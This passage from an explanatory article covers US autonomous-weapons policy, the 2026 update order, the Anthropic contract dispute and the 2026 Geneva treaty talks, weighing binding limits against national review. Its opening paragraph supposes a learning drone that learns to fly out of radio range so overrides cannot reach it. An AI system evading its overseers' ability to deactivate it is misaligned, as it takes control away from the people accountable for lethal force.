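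The directive also barely addresses learning. The Pentagon's AI principles, which it repeats, require the ability to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. A drone that had learned to fly behind a ridge, out of radio range, would still have a working off switch, but a radio command could not reach it. The directive requires tests to look for unexpected behaviour of this kind, but it does not require engineers to check specifically whether overrides have changed what an agent learns.

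### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 version is the best available guide to US policy, though it may be out of date.

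The order followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. According to the Associated Press's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the company wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Anthropic sued after the government tried to stop federal agencies from using its chatbot and moved to label the company a supply chain risk.

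Other Pentagon guidance is moving towards more autonomy. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports on a targeting manual, approved in April 2026 but not published, that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." This would change the human role from approval to veto. The manual also suggests that the speed of war and enemy advances in AI may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That may describe current practice, but the 2023 directive doesn't require it.

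Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. A useful update for weapons operating under jamming would restore the rule on lost communications and apply it to what the weapon does, regardless of what its designers intended.

### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a new protocol could cover autonomous weapons. Members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal.

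Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of possible rules. They left open whether the rules would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Ukraine, despite its wide use of terminal guidance, was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

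The conference opened on 16 November and ended after four in the morning on 21 November. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections about procedure, and that negotiators spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words.

Under the compromise, the expert group has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) and stressed that a binding agreement was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted such an agreement by the end of 2026. Human Rights Watch accused the conference of "pushing the can down the road", as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports.

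Some observers and former military officials think governments should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, where one country could not block the rest. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, so many might take part. But a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and the opponents in Geneva include some of the largest arms producers.

### The case for binding limits

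The International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to keep control over decisions to use force, while US diplomats have long preferred the directive's phrase about human judgment. The difference matters after launch, because a planner who approves a set of plays and then loses radio contact has exercised judgment but can control the attack only through limits loaded beforehand.

The Red Cross bases its case on the law of war. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. A person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what, when or where it will strike. People who can't predict and limit the weapon's effects will find it difficult to obey these rules.

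This argument is strongest for the rule against disproportionate harm. A strike on a launcher may be lawful or unlawful depending on who is standing beside it at that minute. A person who approved the strike an hour earlier can't know who will be there, and even a weapon that recognises launchers perfectly would have to weigh the lives of any civilians nearby against the value of the target.

The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles could probably stay in service under such rules. The UN human rights office also asks who would answer for a machine's mistake, and warns that criminals and armed groups could get hold of weapons that target people.

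Supporters of a treaty can also point to how easily national policy changes. The Pentagon dropped its rule on lost communications in a revision that it said left the core unchanged, and it revised its targeting manual without telling the public. A government can withdraw from a treaty too, but other countries would at least know. Human Rights Watch adds that the directive does nothing to stop autonomous weapons from spreading to other countries.

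### The case for existing law and national review

Opponents of a new treaty can reply that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. A commander breaks that law by knowingly sending a drone that can't tell a bus from a tank into a crowded town, whatever software the drone uses. In the United States, lawyers must also review each weapon.

In a national review, reviewers can judge one weapon in one setting, so they might accept automatic fire from a gun at sea and reject the same degree of autonomy in a drone over a city. A treaty has to use general terms, and negotiators might set its limits badly while governments still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. For example, if they required human approval for every shot, sailors could lose the only defence fast enough to save them.

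A treaty would also be hard to enforce. The same drone can wait for approval or attack by itself, depending on its software, and an inspector who sees one version can't be sure that the owner won't load another. A country that obeyed the treaty might then face an enemy that secretly broke it. This is a serious argument against relying on a treaty alone, though it applies equally to national rules, which other countries can't inspect at all.

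The case for national review also depends on the quality of the reviews, which are under pressure to move faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo signed on 28 September 2026 asks lawyers to finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. It also bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. These limits are defensible for a simple jammer, since delay leaves troops exposed to drones, but ten days would be very short for a weapon whose learning software behaves differently in each new place.

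The US position is also closer to the Red Cross's than US opposition to binding rules in Geneva suggests. The directive already limits every attack in time and area, and it exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review only when they select equipment as targets. The two disagree most about weapons that select people. The Red Cross would ban these weapons, while the Pentagon could approve them after a review or, in an emergency, without one.

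A narrower rule might be easier to agree on. For ten years, the United States required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles not choose new targets after losing communications. Negotiators could propose the same rule for every uncrewed weapon that attacks people or crewed vehicles, but exempt guns that defend ships against missiles. Countries that expect heavy jamming would probably object, because their jammed weapons could no longer attack new targets on their own.
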